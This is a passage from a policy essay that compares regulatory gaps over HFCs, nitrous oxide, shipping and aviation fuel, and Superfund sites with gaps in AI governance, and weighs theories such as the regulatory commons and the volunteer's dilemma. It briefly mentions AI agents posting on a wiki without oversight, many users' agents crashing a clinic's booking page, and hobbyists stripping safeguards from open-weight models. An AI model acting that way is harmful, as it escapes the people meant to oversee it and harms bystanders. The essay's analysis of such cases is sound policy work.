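Congress closed the gap behind AIG's swaps within two years of the company's rescue. Governments took about 25 years to close a comparable gap in environmental law over the gases in refrigerators and air conditioners.

### Refrigerants that spared the ozone layer

For decades, most refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). When CFCs leak, they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight splits them and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer means more skin cancer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFC production, and they later agreed to phase it out.

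From about 1990, chemical companies replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do almost no harm to ozone. But HFCs warm the climate. Over a century, a kilogram of HFC-134a, the standard gas in car air conditioners from the mid-1990s, has roughly the same warming effect as 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The switch helped the climate at first, because CFCs were even stronger greenhouse gases. But demand for cooling kept growing, and the Montreal Protocol set no limit on HFCs because its purpose was to protect ozone.

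The climate treaties covered HFCs, but only weakly. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialized countries a combined target for a group of six greenhouse gases that included HFCs. A country that had to cut its total from 100 million tonnes to 95 million could let its HFCs grow from 1 million to 3 million if it cut the other gases from 99 million to 92 million. Developing countries, where sales of air conditioners were growing fastest, had no targets, and the United States never ratified the treaty. By 2016, worldwide HFC consumption was growing by 10 to 15% a year, according to the UN Environment Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). At that rate it would double every five to seven years.

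### The Kigali Amendment

In 2009 the island states of Mauritius and Micronesia proposed adding HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. Some governments objected that an ozone treaty should not regulate gases that do not deplete ozone. Supporters found a legal basis in the Protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention, which requires countries to protect people and the environment from adverse effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer.

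The talks lasted seven years and ended after an all-night session in Kigali, Rwanda, on 15 October 2016. The agreement gave three groups of countries different schedules.

| Countries | Limits begin | Final cut |
|---|---|---|
| Industrialized countries | 2019 | 85% by 2036 |
| Most developing countries | 2024 | 80% by 2045 |
| India, Saudi Arabia and eight others | 2028 | 85% by 2047 |

The gap therefore lasted about 26 years, counting from 1990 to the agreement, and longer if one counts to the first limits.

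The UN Environment Ozone Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent emissions by 2050. That would avoid 0.1°C of warming by mid-century and up to 0.5°C by 2100. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites a range of 0.3 to 0.5°C by 2100, from the 2022 scientific assessment of ozone depletion. These estimates depend on what quantity of HFCs countries would have used without the amendment, and some countries were already restricting HFCs under their own laws. But the early results are good. Worldwide HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, and 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment.

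The ozone treaty suited HFCs better because of what it measures. A climate treaty counts emissions, so a government has to estimate how much gas leaks from millions of appliances. The Montreal Protocol counts how much enters a country's economy, using a simple formula:

consumption = production + imports − exports

If a country makes 10,000 tonnes of a gas, imports 3,000 and exports 5,000, it consumes 8,000. After a 10% cut, it may consume 7,200. For HFCs, the treaty converts tonnes of gas into carbon dioxide equivalents, so a country can also comply by switching to weaker gases. Officials can get these figures from a fairly small number of factories and importers, and they can refuse a license to an importer who would push the country over its limit. A single government therefore has the duty to limit HFCs, the information to count them and the power to enforce the limit.

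It also helped that substitutes already existed for many uses, that the same companies had been through earlier phase-outs, and that the Protocol had a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

The move could also have opened a new gap. The climate treaties cover greenhouse gases "not controlled by the Montreal Protocol", so adding HFCs to the Protocol might have removed them from the climate treaties. Negotiators prevented this with an article stating that countries' climate commitments on HFCs remain in place.

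The closest AI case is OpenAI's July test. The EU's AI Office has the right expertise, but its reporting rules don't cover unreleased models. As with HFCs, legislators could extend an existing body's remit. But the two cases differ in what regulators can observe. A refrigerant has to leave the factory to be useful, so officials can count it as it leaves. An experimental model can do damage while the developer is still testing it, and the AI Office would probably have to rely on the developer to find out.

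### Nitrous oxide

Nitrous oxide depletes the ozone layer and warms the climate, but the Montreal Protocol does not control it. Researchers at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported in 2009 that it had become the most important ozone-depleting gas that people emit.

Scientists compare such gases by multiplying the amount emitted by an "ozone depletion potential", which is 1 for a common CFC called CFC-11. The figure for nitrous oxide is only about 0.017, but people emit roughly 11 million tonnes a year:

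11,000,000 × 0.017 ≈ 187,000 tonnes of CFC-11

Nitrous oxide emissions from human activity do more than twice as much ozone damage each year as all the CFCs that still leak. The Montreal Protocol does not control the gas, although the Vienna Convention of 1985 had already listed it in an annex as one that could affect ozone.

Nitrous oxide is hard to regulate mainly because most human-caused emissions come from farming. Bacteria in the soil turn part of the nitrogen in fertilizer and manure into the gas. If a farmer spreads 150 kilograms of nitrogen on a hectare of wheat, about 1% of it typically escapes this way, forming about 2.4 kilograms of nitrous oxide once the oxygen is included. Over a century, this has the same warming effect as about 640 kilograms of carbon dioxide. Because the gas forms in soil and not in factories, governments cannot cap its production or count it at customs.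 They could limit fertilizer instead, but they would risk smaller harvests. Farmers can waste less fertilizer, but the resulting cut in emissions varies from field to field and is expensive to measure.

This doesn't explain why the Montreal Protocol leaves out nitrous oxide from chemical plants. Some factories that make ingredients for nylon and fertilizer release the gas, and existing equipment can destroy most of it at low cost. The Protocol's Kigali Amendment already requires countries to destroy HFC-23, an unwanted by-product of refrigerant factories, as far as practicable. Governments could write the same rule for nitrous oxide from chemical plants.

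Countries have probably not regulated industrial nitrous oxide under the ozone treaty because doing so would bring only a small gain and require a long argument. Industry produces only a small share of the nitrous oxide that people emit, and farming countries may fear that a rule for factories would lead to one for farms. The Kyoto Protocol already included the gas, so opponents of action under the ozone treaty can say that the climate talks should deal with it. In those talks, countries largely choose which gases to cut. The law professor William Buzbee uses the term "regulatory commons" for problems like this, which many regulators could address but each can leave to the others.

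Moltbook and the clinic's crashed booking page resemble nitrous oxide emissions from fertilizer, because many people each do something ordinary and lawful, and their combined actions cause harm. But nitrous oxide emissions add up predictably, so a government can estimate a country's total from its fertilizer sales without visiting individual farms. Multiplying the effect of one agent by 90,000 doesn't give the combined effect of 90,000 agents, because each agent's behavior depends on what the others do.

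### Fuel that no country counts

A ship owned by a Greek company and registered in Liberia might refuel in Singapore and carry Chinese goods to Brazil. Five countries have some connection to its emissions, but it releases most of them on the high seas, outside the territory of all five.

Negotiators under the UNFCCC, the UN's main climate treaty, never agreed on how to divide emissions from international aviation and shipping among countries. The UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport* explains that, under the rule they adopted instead, countries calculate the emissions from fuel for international journeys but report them separately from their national totals. National targets under the Kyoto Protocol applied to those totals, so no country's target covered these emissions.

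The Kyoto Protocol left shipping and aviation emissions to two UN agencies, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), through which industrialized countries were to pursue cuts. Karim and Alam's *Climate change and reduction of emissions of greenhouse gases from ships* (2010) examines the conflict of principles this created at the IMO. Under the climate treaties, rich countries were supposed to do more than poor ones. The IMO traditionally treats all ships alike, because if strict rules applied only to ships registered in rich countries, owners could register elsewhere.

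The campaign group Transport & Environment's *Bunker fuels and the Kyoto Protocol* said in 2009 that, almost 12 years after the protocol was adopted, neither the International Maritime Organization (IMO) nor the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) had agreed on a single binding measure. The IMO adopted its first, efficiency standards for new ships, in 2011.

### The IMO's net-zero rules

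Shipping produces nearly 3% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. In 2023 the IMO set a target of reaching net zero by about 2050, and in April 2025 its environment committee approved draft rules for meeting that target, called the Net-Zero Framework. The draft rules combined a worldwide fuel standard with a price on emissions (IMO, 2025).

The draft set two limits on emissions per unit of energy, one stricter than the other. Ships would initially have paid $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the looser one. The money would have gone into a fund, partly to help developing countries adopt cleaner shipping.

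The IMO was due to adopt rules that included a global fee for shipping emissions in October 2025. ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026) describes how the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that supported the fee, and governments then approved a Saudi motion to wait a year. They met in London in the week ending 4 December 2026 and postponed the decision again.

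This time, negotiators agreed on an outline for a new text. They will work on it in April 2027, and the rules would take effect in 2029, with ships having to comply from 2030 (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the outline replaces the two limits with a single limit that would split in two at an unspecified later date. It also leaves the targets open and would let shipping companies invest in green projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work".

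The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote, arguing that forcing a vote could make it harder to agree on the detailed guidelines and checks that the rules need. His concern is reasonable, because governments that lost the vote would still have to certify their own ships. But waiting could also prolong emissions. Large ships last about 25 years, so one ordered in 2026 could still be burning oil after the 2050 target date.

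Some of the opposition concerned the agency's remit. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reports that several delegations said mandatory payments fall outside the part of the IMO's pollution treaty that the framework would amend. Opponents of regulating HFCs under the ozone treaty had made a similar argument and eventually dropped it. But the United States supported the Kigali Amendment, and it is helping to block the shipping fee.

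The IMO has had the job since 1997, and it collects data on the fuel that large ships burn. But it cannot act when enough of its members, or a few very powerful ones, refuse. Tuvalu's minister Simon Kofe said after the meeting that his country might pursue the matter elsewhere, including at the International Court of Justice.

### Paying for growth in air travel

ICAO got further than the IMO, although its scheme asks little of airlines. In 2016 its members agreed on CORSIA, under which airlines pay for projects that reduce or avoid emissions elsewhere. EASA's *ICAO Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA)*, a page by the EU's aviation safety agency, gives the calculation that applies until 2032:

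tonnes to offset = airline's covered emissions × sector growth factor

The growth factor depends on how far the total emissions of all airlines on the covered routes exceed a baseline, which is now 85% of their 2019 level. The factor for 2024 was 15.4%, so an airline with a million tonnes of covered emissions had to offset 154,000 tonnes. At the estimated price of $10 to $40 a tonne, that costs between $1.5 million and $6.2 million.

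The formula gives an individual airline little reason to pollute less. An airline that cut its emissions by 100,000 tonnes would have to buy 15,400 fewer credits, saving only $1.54 to $6.16 per tonne. Cutting a tonne with cleaner fuel costs far more. EASA estimates that credits for 2024 to 2026 will cost airlines 0.07 to 0.15% of their operating costs. Airlines had to offset nothing from 2021 to 2023 because traffic on the covered routes had not returned to its pre-pandemic level.

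The number of participating countries rose from 88 in 2021 to 130 in 2026. Participation is voluntary until the end of 2026, and from 2027 the scheme applies to all non-exempt ICAO members. But Transport & Environment's *Flying blind* points out that several large markets, including China and the United States, have not written the scheme into national law. The group also argues that most of the available credits do not represent real reductions.

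The European Union had planned to charge for all flights to and from Europe, but in 2012 it suspended the charge on most international flights to give ICAO time to agree on a global measure. In July 2026 the European Commission concluded that CORSIA, ICAO's global scheme, was still not strong enough. GreenAir News reports that the Commission proposed to charge for departing flights of up to about 5,000 kilometers from 2029, which would include flights to Dubai but not to New York or Beijing. ICAO (2026) objected that this would duplicate and undermine the only worldwide measure. ICAO is right that airlines could pay twice, though the Commission proposes to deduct what they spend on CORSIA. It is more troubling that opponents of stronger regional schemes have cited the weak global one for a decade.

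Model chains that cross borders pose a similar problem. With Composer 2, as with the Greek ship, each government could regulate only its own part. But ships have to enter ports, where inspectors can read the fuel records and detain a vessel that breaks the rules. Since 2024, the EU has used this control over ports to charge ships for half of their emissions on voyages between European ports and the rest of the world. A model can be downloaded across a border without inspection, often with no record of what it was built from. AI also has no equivalent of the IMO, where governments can at least negotiate.

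### Superfund and vanished polluters

Governments can find and charge shipping companies once they agree to do it. The United States faced a different problem in the late 1970s, when residents of Love Canal, a neighborhood of Niagara Falls, discovered chemicals seeping into their basements. A company had buried about 21,000 tons of waste there decades earlier and then sold the land to the school board for a dollar. Many of the companies behind similar dumps across the country had closed or gone bankrupt.

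Congress responded in December 1980 with a law generally known as Superfund, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) administers. The EPA can pursue the current owner of a site, whoever owned or ran it when the dumping took place, the companies that sent their waste there and the haulers who chose the site. Their liability has three unusual features:

- It is *strict*, so the EPA does not have to prove that anyone was careless.
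- It is *retroactive*, so it covers dumping before 1980, even if the dumping was legal at the time.
- It is usually *joint and several*, so the EPA can demand the whole cost from any one of them if there is no reasonable way to divide the harm.

The *orphan share* is the part of a clean-up bill owed by companies that no longer exist or cannot pay. A trust fund pays for clean-ups when the EPA can find nobody to charge. Congress originally financed the fund mainly through taxes on oil and chemicals.

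### Dividing a clean-up bill

Suppose four companies dumped similar waste at a site that costs $60 million to clean up. Company A dumped 40% of the waste, B 25%, C 10% and D the other 25%. D went bankrupt years ago, leaving an orphan share of $15 million.

| Company | If each pays only for its own waste | If the survivors also cover D |
|---|---|---|
| A | $24 million | $32 million |
| B | $15 million | $20 million |
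| C | $6 million | $8 million |
| D | Nothing | Nothing |
| Public or trust fund | $15 million | Nothing |

In the last column, the survivors split the bill in proportion to the waste each dumped, so A pays 40/75 of $60 million. The EPA could instead send A the entire bill, and A would then have to recover $28 million from B and C. If C went bankrupt in the meantime, A and B would have to cover its share too. Since 1996 the EPA has often absorbed part of the orphan share when companies agree to settle.

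Courts sometimes divide the harm instead. In *Burlington Northern* (2009), two railroads had leased part of a contaminated site in California to a chemical distributor, which later went out of business. The trial judge multiplied the railroads' share of the land (19%) by their share of the time (45%) and by the share of contamination caused by chemicals spilled on their part (about two-thirds). This came to roughly 6%, which the judge raised to 9% to allow for error. The Supreme Court accepted that figure and found that Shell, which had supplied some of the chemicals, owed nothing, so taxpayers bore most of the cost.

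### Cost, delay and fairness

According to the EPA, the responsible parties carry out or pay for about 70% of clean-ups. Without the broad liability rules, the public would probably have paid for many of these. The clean-ups also seem to improve health. The economists Janet Currie, Michael Greenstone and Enrico Moretti found in 2011 that they reduced birth defects by about 20 to 25% among babies born nearby.

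But a lot of the money went to lawyers. The research organization RAND studied 18 sites in the early 1990s and found that legal and other transaction costs made up about a third of what private companies spent. RAND had earlier estimated that this share was 88% for insurers in the late 1980s, largely because they were disputing whether their policies covered the damage. Joint liability encourages legal disputes, since a company can reduce its own bill by finding another polluter to share the cost.

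Superfund has also been slow. The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that clean-ups completed in 1996 had taken more than ten years on average after the site was put on the national priority list. Getting onto the list had often taken years as well. More than 1,300 sites were still on the list in 2025.

The fund ran short after Congress let the industry taxes expire at the end of 1995. Ordinary taxpayers took over most of the cost, and the GAO found that the program's annual budget, adjusted for inflation, fell from about $2 billion in 1999 to $1.1 billion in 2013. The number of sites where the EPA finished construction each year fell by 84%, though partly because the remaining sites were harder. The chemical tax returned in 2022 and the oil tax in 2023.

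Companies understandably call retroactive liability unfair, since someone who paid a licensed hauler in 1965 and broke no law could face a bill for millions. Joint liability also reached very small contributors. In the 1990s, a restaurant owner in Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, faced a claim for about $76,000 over ordinary garbage sent to a landfill. Congress exempted most such people in 2002. The argument for liability is that somebody has to pay, and companies that saved money by dumping waste have a weaker claim to be spared than neighbors who gained nothing. The industry taxes are a compromise because they spread the orphan share over many companies, including careful ones.

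In AI, the nearest equivalent of a vanished polluter is a hobbyist who strips the safeguards from an open-weight model, uploads it under an invented name and disappears. Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 also kept circulating after the model lost its maintainer. A law like Superfund could make the companies that host such a model or sell products built on it liable, and a levy on developers could compensate victims when nobody else can pay.

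Land, however, stays in one place and nearly always has a current owner whom the EPA can name. The clean-up can end once workers have removed or sealed the waste. A model's copies can sit on thousands of private computers, and paying for the harm done by one copy does not remove the others. Retroactive liability would also be harder to justify for a volunteer who gave a model away than for a company that saved money by burying its waste.

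## What the cases share and where they differ

The last case is Superfund sites whose polluters have vanished. The table shows who came closest to having the duty, information and power to deal with each risk.

| Case | Duty | Information | Power | Mainly missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | OpenAI, disputed for lesser harm | OpenAI, in pieces | OpenAI | A clear duty |
| German wiki | OpenAI, with no clear duty to report | OpenAI | OpenAI | A clear duty |
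| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Nobody, toward customers abroad | Anthropic | US Commerce Department | Duty |
| HFCs before 2016 | Climate treaties, weakly | Factories and importers | Members of the ozone treaty | Duty |
| Nitrous oxide | Climate treaties, weakly | Governments, as estimates | Governments | Duty |
| AIG's swaps | Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) | AIG | Probably the OTS | Information |
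| Flash crash | SEC and CFTC | Exchanges and brokers, in pieces | SEC, CFTC and exchanges | Information |
| Composer 2 in Europe | AI Office | Partly Moonshot AI in Beijing | AI Office | Information |
| Hiring tool in Spain | Spanish authority and AI Office | Three companies, in pieces | Spanish authority and AI Office | Information |
| Two shops' pricing agents | UK competition regulator (CMA), in general terms | Each shop, about its own agent | CMA | Information |
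| British pension funds, 2022 | Financial Policy Committee | Financial Policy Committee | Other regulators | Power |
| Ships and aircraft | IMO and ICAO | IMO and ICAO | Member states, if enough agree | Power |
| Northern Rock, 2007 | Three British institutions | Financial Services Authority | Bank of England and Treasury | One body with all three |
| Polluters before Superfund | Companies that had often closed | Often nobody, until chemicals surfaced | Nobody with enough money | Duty and power |
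| Altered open-weight models | Almost nobody | Whoever made the change | Nobody, over copies already downloaded | Duty and power |
| Agents with many owners | Nobody, for the group | Users, model companies and websites, in pieces | Each owner, over its own agent | All three |

### Duty, information or power

Where the main thing missing was a duty to act, somebody could usually have acted with the means they already had. OpenAI could have stopped its agents on the wiki sooner and told the public. The ozone treaty's members already controlled CFCs and could have controlled HFCs in the same way. Creating a duty takes only a new rule, but agreeing on that rule can be slow. Governments took about 26 years to agree on one for HFCs, and they still have not agreed on one for nitrous oxide under the ozone treaty.

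The cases differ more in why information is missing. A regulator with the right to demand documents could have found out what AIG owed on its swaps, and could compare the two shops' records. That right wouldn't reveal which model each agent on Moltbook used, because the public archive doesn't include this information and nobody kept a record of it.

The cases differ in whether any institution has the power to act. The Financial Policy Committee could not make the pension funds hold more cash, but other regulators could have. In contrast, no government, host or developer can recall every copy of an altered model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Reassigning responsibilities could help with the pension funds, but it would not make it possible to recall the model.

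The Northern Rock case is unusual because duty, information and power all existed across three institutions that were supposed to work together. The Hugging Face breach resembles it on a smaller scale, except that the people who failed to combine what they knew all worked for one company.

### Does dividing governance create gaps?

One argument holds that any divided system of governance will have gaps:

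1. Lawmakers define each regulator's remit by an object, such as a product, a company or a chemical.
2. Some risks arise from relations between objects.
3. Therefore, no remit contains those risks.

Many AI and environmental rules apply to specific technologies, substances or companies. The EU AI Act covers certain systems and models, California's frontier law covers models above a training threshold and their developers, and the Montreal Protocol covers listed gases. But the Financial Policy Committee looks at the entire British financial system, and the Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a market, which consists largely of relations between buyers and sellers.

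Tort and criminal law are a bigger problem for the argument. Negligence law has no list of products and can apply to anyone who carelessly causes foreseeable harm, whether with a horse or a language model. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* similarly argues that most laws can govern most uses of AI most of the time, and UK regulators take a similar view of AI agents.

Courts can even deal with harm that arises only from a combination of acts. In the English case *Lambton v Mellish* (1894), two rival refreshment contractors beside a common each played an organ to attract customers, and the noise was unbearable for a neighbor. The judge granted orders against both, reasoning that each knew what the other was doing and so could be held responsible for the combined noise, even if one organ alone would have been lawful. The law of criminal conspiracy goes further by making an agreement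 between people the offence itself.

The claim about objects is therefore false as a general statement, but a weaker version is true. Courts usually need a defendant who did something wrong and someone willing to bring the case. The neighbor knew who was playing the organs, and the two players could hear each other. If ten thousand people's agents crash a clinic's booking page, each owner may know nothing about the others, and each contributes almost nothing to the crash. The shops' agents do respond to each other, but the law allows a business to match a public price.

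The claim about relations is easier to defend. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that groups of agents can fail in ways that a single agent cannot, even when one organization runs them all and their objectives are aligned. The two self-driving cars that block an ambulance are a simple example. But if such failures occur under a single owner, divided governance cannot be their cause. OpenAI alone, for example, ran its agents on the German wiki. Conversely, the gap around HFCs arose because a gas was missing from a list, not because of relations between objects.

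It also doesn't follow that dividing responsibility among institutions makes gaps unavoidable, because lawmakers can make an institution responsible for interactions. A stock exchange's trading halt, for example, responds to a price that all the traders produce together, so nobody has to decide which trader is at fault. Article 72 of the EU AI Act, on monitoring high-risk systems, is a weaker attempt to cover interactions. The argument still gives lawmakers a good reason to check whether anyone is responsible for them.

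A single regulator could lose information between its own departments, as OpenAI did. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, Freeman and Rossi (2012) study US agencies with overlapping and fragmented powers and argue that merging agencies or removing functions will not solve the resulting problems.

Participants in an April 2026 policy dialogue on AI also broadly agreed that the growing number of rules and frameworks is not itself the problem, according to *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026). Some complained, however, that organizations spend effort reconciling overlapping requirements instead of improving their practices, and that this falls hardest on small organizations. They also warned that harmonization can settle on the weakest standard that everyone accepts. Adding regulators to close gaps could therefore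 increase compliance work, while removing them to reduce that work could open new gaps.

### When many regulators could act

Nitrous oxide was an example of a regulatory commons, a problem that many regulators could address but none has to. The name comes from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture by each grazing too many animals. In Buzbee's version, the shared resource is the opportunity to regulate, and the danger is that no regulator uses it.

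His argument starts with a situation in which several regulators have potential authority over a harm, their jurisdictions do not match its causes and effects, and none has primary authority. People who want action then don't know which regulator to approach. If 300 people split their complaints evenly among six regulators, each regulator receives 50 and may think the problem is minor.

Regulators also have little to gain by going first, and doing nothing is safer for each of them. A regulator is unlikely to be blamed for inaction, since others could have acted too. If it does act, other regulators may make its rule ineffective through decisions it cannot control, and it may have to share the credit.

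Buzbee's conditions for a regulatory commons fit nitrous oxide well, but they do not fit shipping emissions or AIG's swaps. The IMO has had primary responsibility for shipping emissions since 1997, and Congress had barred several potential regulators of AIG's swaps from acting.

The claim about split complaints is plausible but hard to verify, because unfiled complaints leave no record. The wiki's moderator, for example, deleted the agents' pages and had no obvious regulator to tell.

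The part about credit is weaker when a harm is famous. California's attorney general sued OpenAI about four months after the Hugging Face breach, although many other authorities might have investigated first. Buzbee allows for this, since he expects occasional and sometimes strict regulation after events that make the public see a crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act fits that pattern. But if inaction before a crisis and action afterward both support the theory, it is hard to test. Better evidence would come from how regulators handle a shared problem before it gets wide publicity. In April 2026, months before the Hugging Face breach, the UK's digital regulators warned that agents were outpacing existing oversight. That counts mildly against the theory, though these regulators already had a joint forum, which many others lack.

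### When no regulator can act

In *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), Jacob Gersen separates two questions about how a legislature divides authority among agencies. The first is whether jurisdictions overlap, meaning that two agencies have authority over the same matter. The second is whether they "underlap", meaning that part of the field belongs to no agency.

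Overlap and underlap can happen at once, so the number of regulators is weak evidence of whether a risk has an owner. AIG had several supervisors, but neither the SEC nor the CFTC could set rules for its swaps. A regulator in an overlap has the authority to act but may wait for another to do so, while a regulator in an underlap lacks that authority even if it wants to act.

Legislators sometimes give agencies overlapping or redundant powers on purpose. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, describes models in which Congress gains strategically from doing so. For instance, a legislature that doubts what one agency tells it can check with another.

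Overlap can also stop companies from choosing a lenient supervisor. In *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, Camacho and Glicksman (2019) argue that Congress overlooked overlap in its response to the financial crisis, and that more of it might have prevented financial institutions from placing themselves solely under the weakest regulator. In AIG's case, owning one small thrift was enough to bring the whole group under the OTS.

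### The problem of many hands

The problem of many hands concerns the people who cause a harm, while Buzbee and Gersen write about the bodies that might regulate it. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem in governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result.

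Sometimes investigators don't know who did what, and better records can help. For example, the official report on the 2010 flash crash did not mention Navinder Singh Sarao, whose trading may have weakened the market that day.

Records help less when each party's contribution is known but looks small. In the Spanish hiring example, an investigator could establish exactly what all three companies did and still struggle to say which one wronged the applicants. Each company could point out that its own choice would have done little harm without the other two.

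When many parties contribute to a risk, it is hard to assign blame afterward, but an institution can still have the job of stopping the harm. Under Superfund, the EPA can make any one of several polluters pay for cleanup without deciding who was most to blame. An exchange can halt trading before anyone knows what started prices falling.

### The volunteer's dilemma

The *volunteer's dilemma*, a simple game theory model introduced by the sociologist Andreas Diekmann in 1985, can explain why several capable regulators might all fail to act. Suppose there are *n* regulators, and any one of them can fix a problem at a cost of *c* to itself. If at least one acts, every regulator gets a benefit of *b*, which is larger than *c*. If none acts, they all get nothing.

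Suppose the burden of acting, *c*, is 0.4 of the benefit, *b*. A lone regulator gains 0.6 of the benefit by acting and nothing by waiting, so it always acts. With two regulators, each would prefer that the other act.

To find what happens, let *q* be the chance that any given regulator stays out. A regulator that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. One that stays out gets *b* unless all the others stay out too, so it can expect *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹). If acting paid more, every regulator would act, and if staying out paid more, none would. The regulators therefore settle where the two are equal, which gives *q*ⁿ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *n* stay out is then:

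P(nobody acts) = *q*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1))

| Regulators | Chance that a given one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 3 | 37% | 25% |
| 10 | 10% | 36% |

In this model, adding regulators makes it more likely that nobody acts. Each new regulator gives the others another reason to wait, which outweighs the chance that the new one will act. As the number of regulators grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 40%, the ratio of cost to benefit.

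These percentages depend on strong assumptions. The regulators have identical costs and benefits, decide at the same time and cannot talk to one another, and one volunteer is enough. Real regulators can talk to each other, and they can act next month if nobody has acted this month. Some problems also need several regulators to act together, which requires a different model.

The game also has equilibria in which one particular regulator always acts and the rest never do. The formula applies only if nothing indicates which regulator should act first, which is close to Buzbee's condition that no regulator has primacy.

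*An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that people volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer, contrary to the formula. The model therefore gives good reason to expect each regulator to try less hard when others could act, but it is poor evidence that ten regulators are more likely than two to leave a problem unaddressed.

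Experts on AI assign responsibility for its risks to more than one group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, defining responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. For most of the 24 risks, the median rating on a five-point scale was 4 or 5 for both developers of general-purpose models and "governance actors". Members of the public and others affected by AI got 2 or 3, although the experts thought them among the most vulnerable.

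A panel can agree that two groups are highly responsible for a risk without agreeing on which should act first. The category "governance actors" also combines governments, regulators and standards bodies, so a panel could agree completely that governance actors are responsible while half its members had a national regulator in mind and the other half a standards committee.

### Which risks the rules mention

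Some researchers look for gaps by recording which risks many governance documents cover. Franklin (2026), in *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks, company policies and international declarations against 29 kinds of risk. A score of 0 meant the document did not address the risk, 1 that it mentioned the risk, 2 that it included provisions for dealing with it, and 3 that it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64.

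After Franklin grouped the risks into eight categories, 58% of the combinations of document and category scored 0, and only 2% scored 3. Economic and societal risks scored lowest. Companies' own policies received some of the highest scores. On alignment and control, Anthropic's voluntary policy scored 2.3, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3.

The low average is less alarming than it looks, because a risk can have a low average even when somebody has a clear duty to deal with it. If one law dealt with a risk fully, scoring 3, and the other 20 documents ignored it, the average for that risk would be 3/21, or about 0.14. The best score for each risk would be more informative. Franklin also chose the 21 documents for their prominence, so the sample leaves out many narrower laws.

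The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* is more thorough. It checks 684 federal documents from January 2020 to 20 January 2026 for 24 risks. A document counted as good coverage only if it described specific measures with clear procedures, typically in at least a paragraph.

Of the 684 documents, 332 mention security weaknesses in AI systems, and 73 of those cover them well. Only nine mention multi-agent risks, and one covers them well. These numbers support the idea that lawmakers neglect risks arising from interactions, but they also have other explanations, such as multi-agent risks being new and technically difficult. Lawmakers also neglect some risks that don't arise from interactions. Only two documents cover AI's environmental harm well, and none mentions the welfare of AI systems.

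Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, classified the documents. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers chose it after a small test that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative still describes a systematic validation study as under way. On an earlier page, *AI Governance Map*, the Initiative warned that the classifier misunderstood "governance failure", so its results for that risk were unusable. The federal study counts 267 documents under the same heading, but that number may be unreliable.

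The federal study also counts proposals alongside laws in force and leaves out most laws that don't specifically concern AI. This omission can matter a lot in finance. Experts rated the sector extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but only 20% of the documents on fraud and manipulation mention it. Ordinary financial law already covers much fraud, so the low figure doesn't mean that nobody is responsible.

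Coverage can also mislead in the other direction. The study describes documents that count as mentioning the risk because they call for departments to coordinate on security, but that assign responsibility to none of them.

### Choice, lobbying, staffing and novelty

Some gaps exist because legislators wanted them. Congress exempted swaps from regulation in 2000, the EU exempted unreleased models from most of the AI Act, and California set a high threshold for its frontier law. These choices may have been mistakes, but they explain the gaps better than divided responsibility among institutions does. By contrast, legislators are unlikely to have considered agents posting on a chemistry teacher's wiki and chosen to leave them unregulated.

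Industry pressure may explain some of those choices. *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, which Just Security published before the EU adopted the AI Act, argues that those with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. It points out that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models in 2022, so governments increasingly depend on companies for expertise. Most states also fear that strict rules would drive innovation elsewhere. These pressures fit the caution of many governments, but they do less to explain why the same government regulates one risk and ignores another. Industry can also favor regulation. Chemical companies with substitutes to sell, for example, had a reason to support limits on HFCs.

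Lobbyists can make use of divided governance. Opponents of limits on HFCs and of the shipping fee objected that the rules lay outside the treaty's remit, but some of them probably disliked the rules for other reasons. The division gave them a respectable objection, though it may not have caused their opposition.

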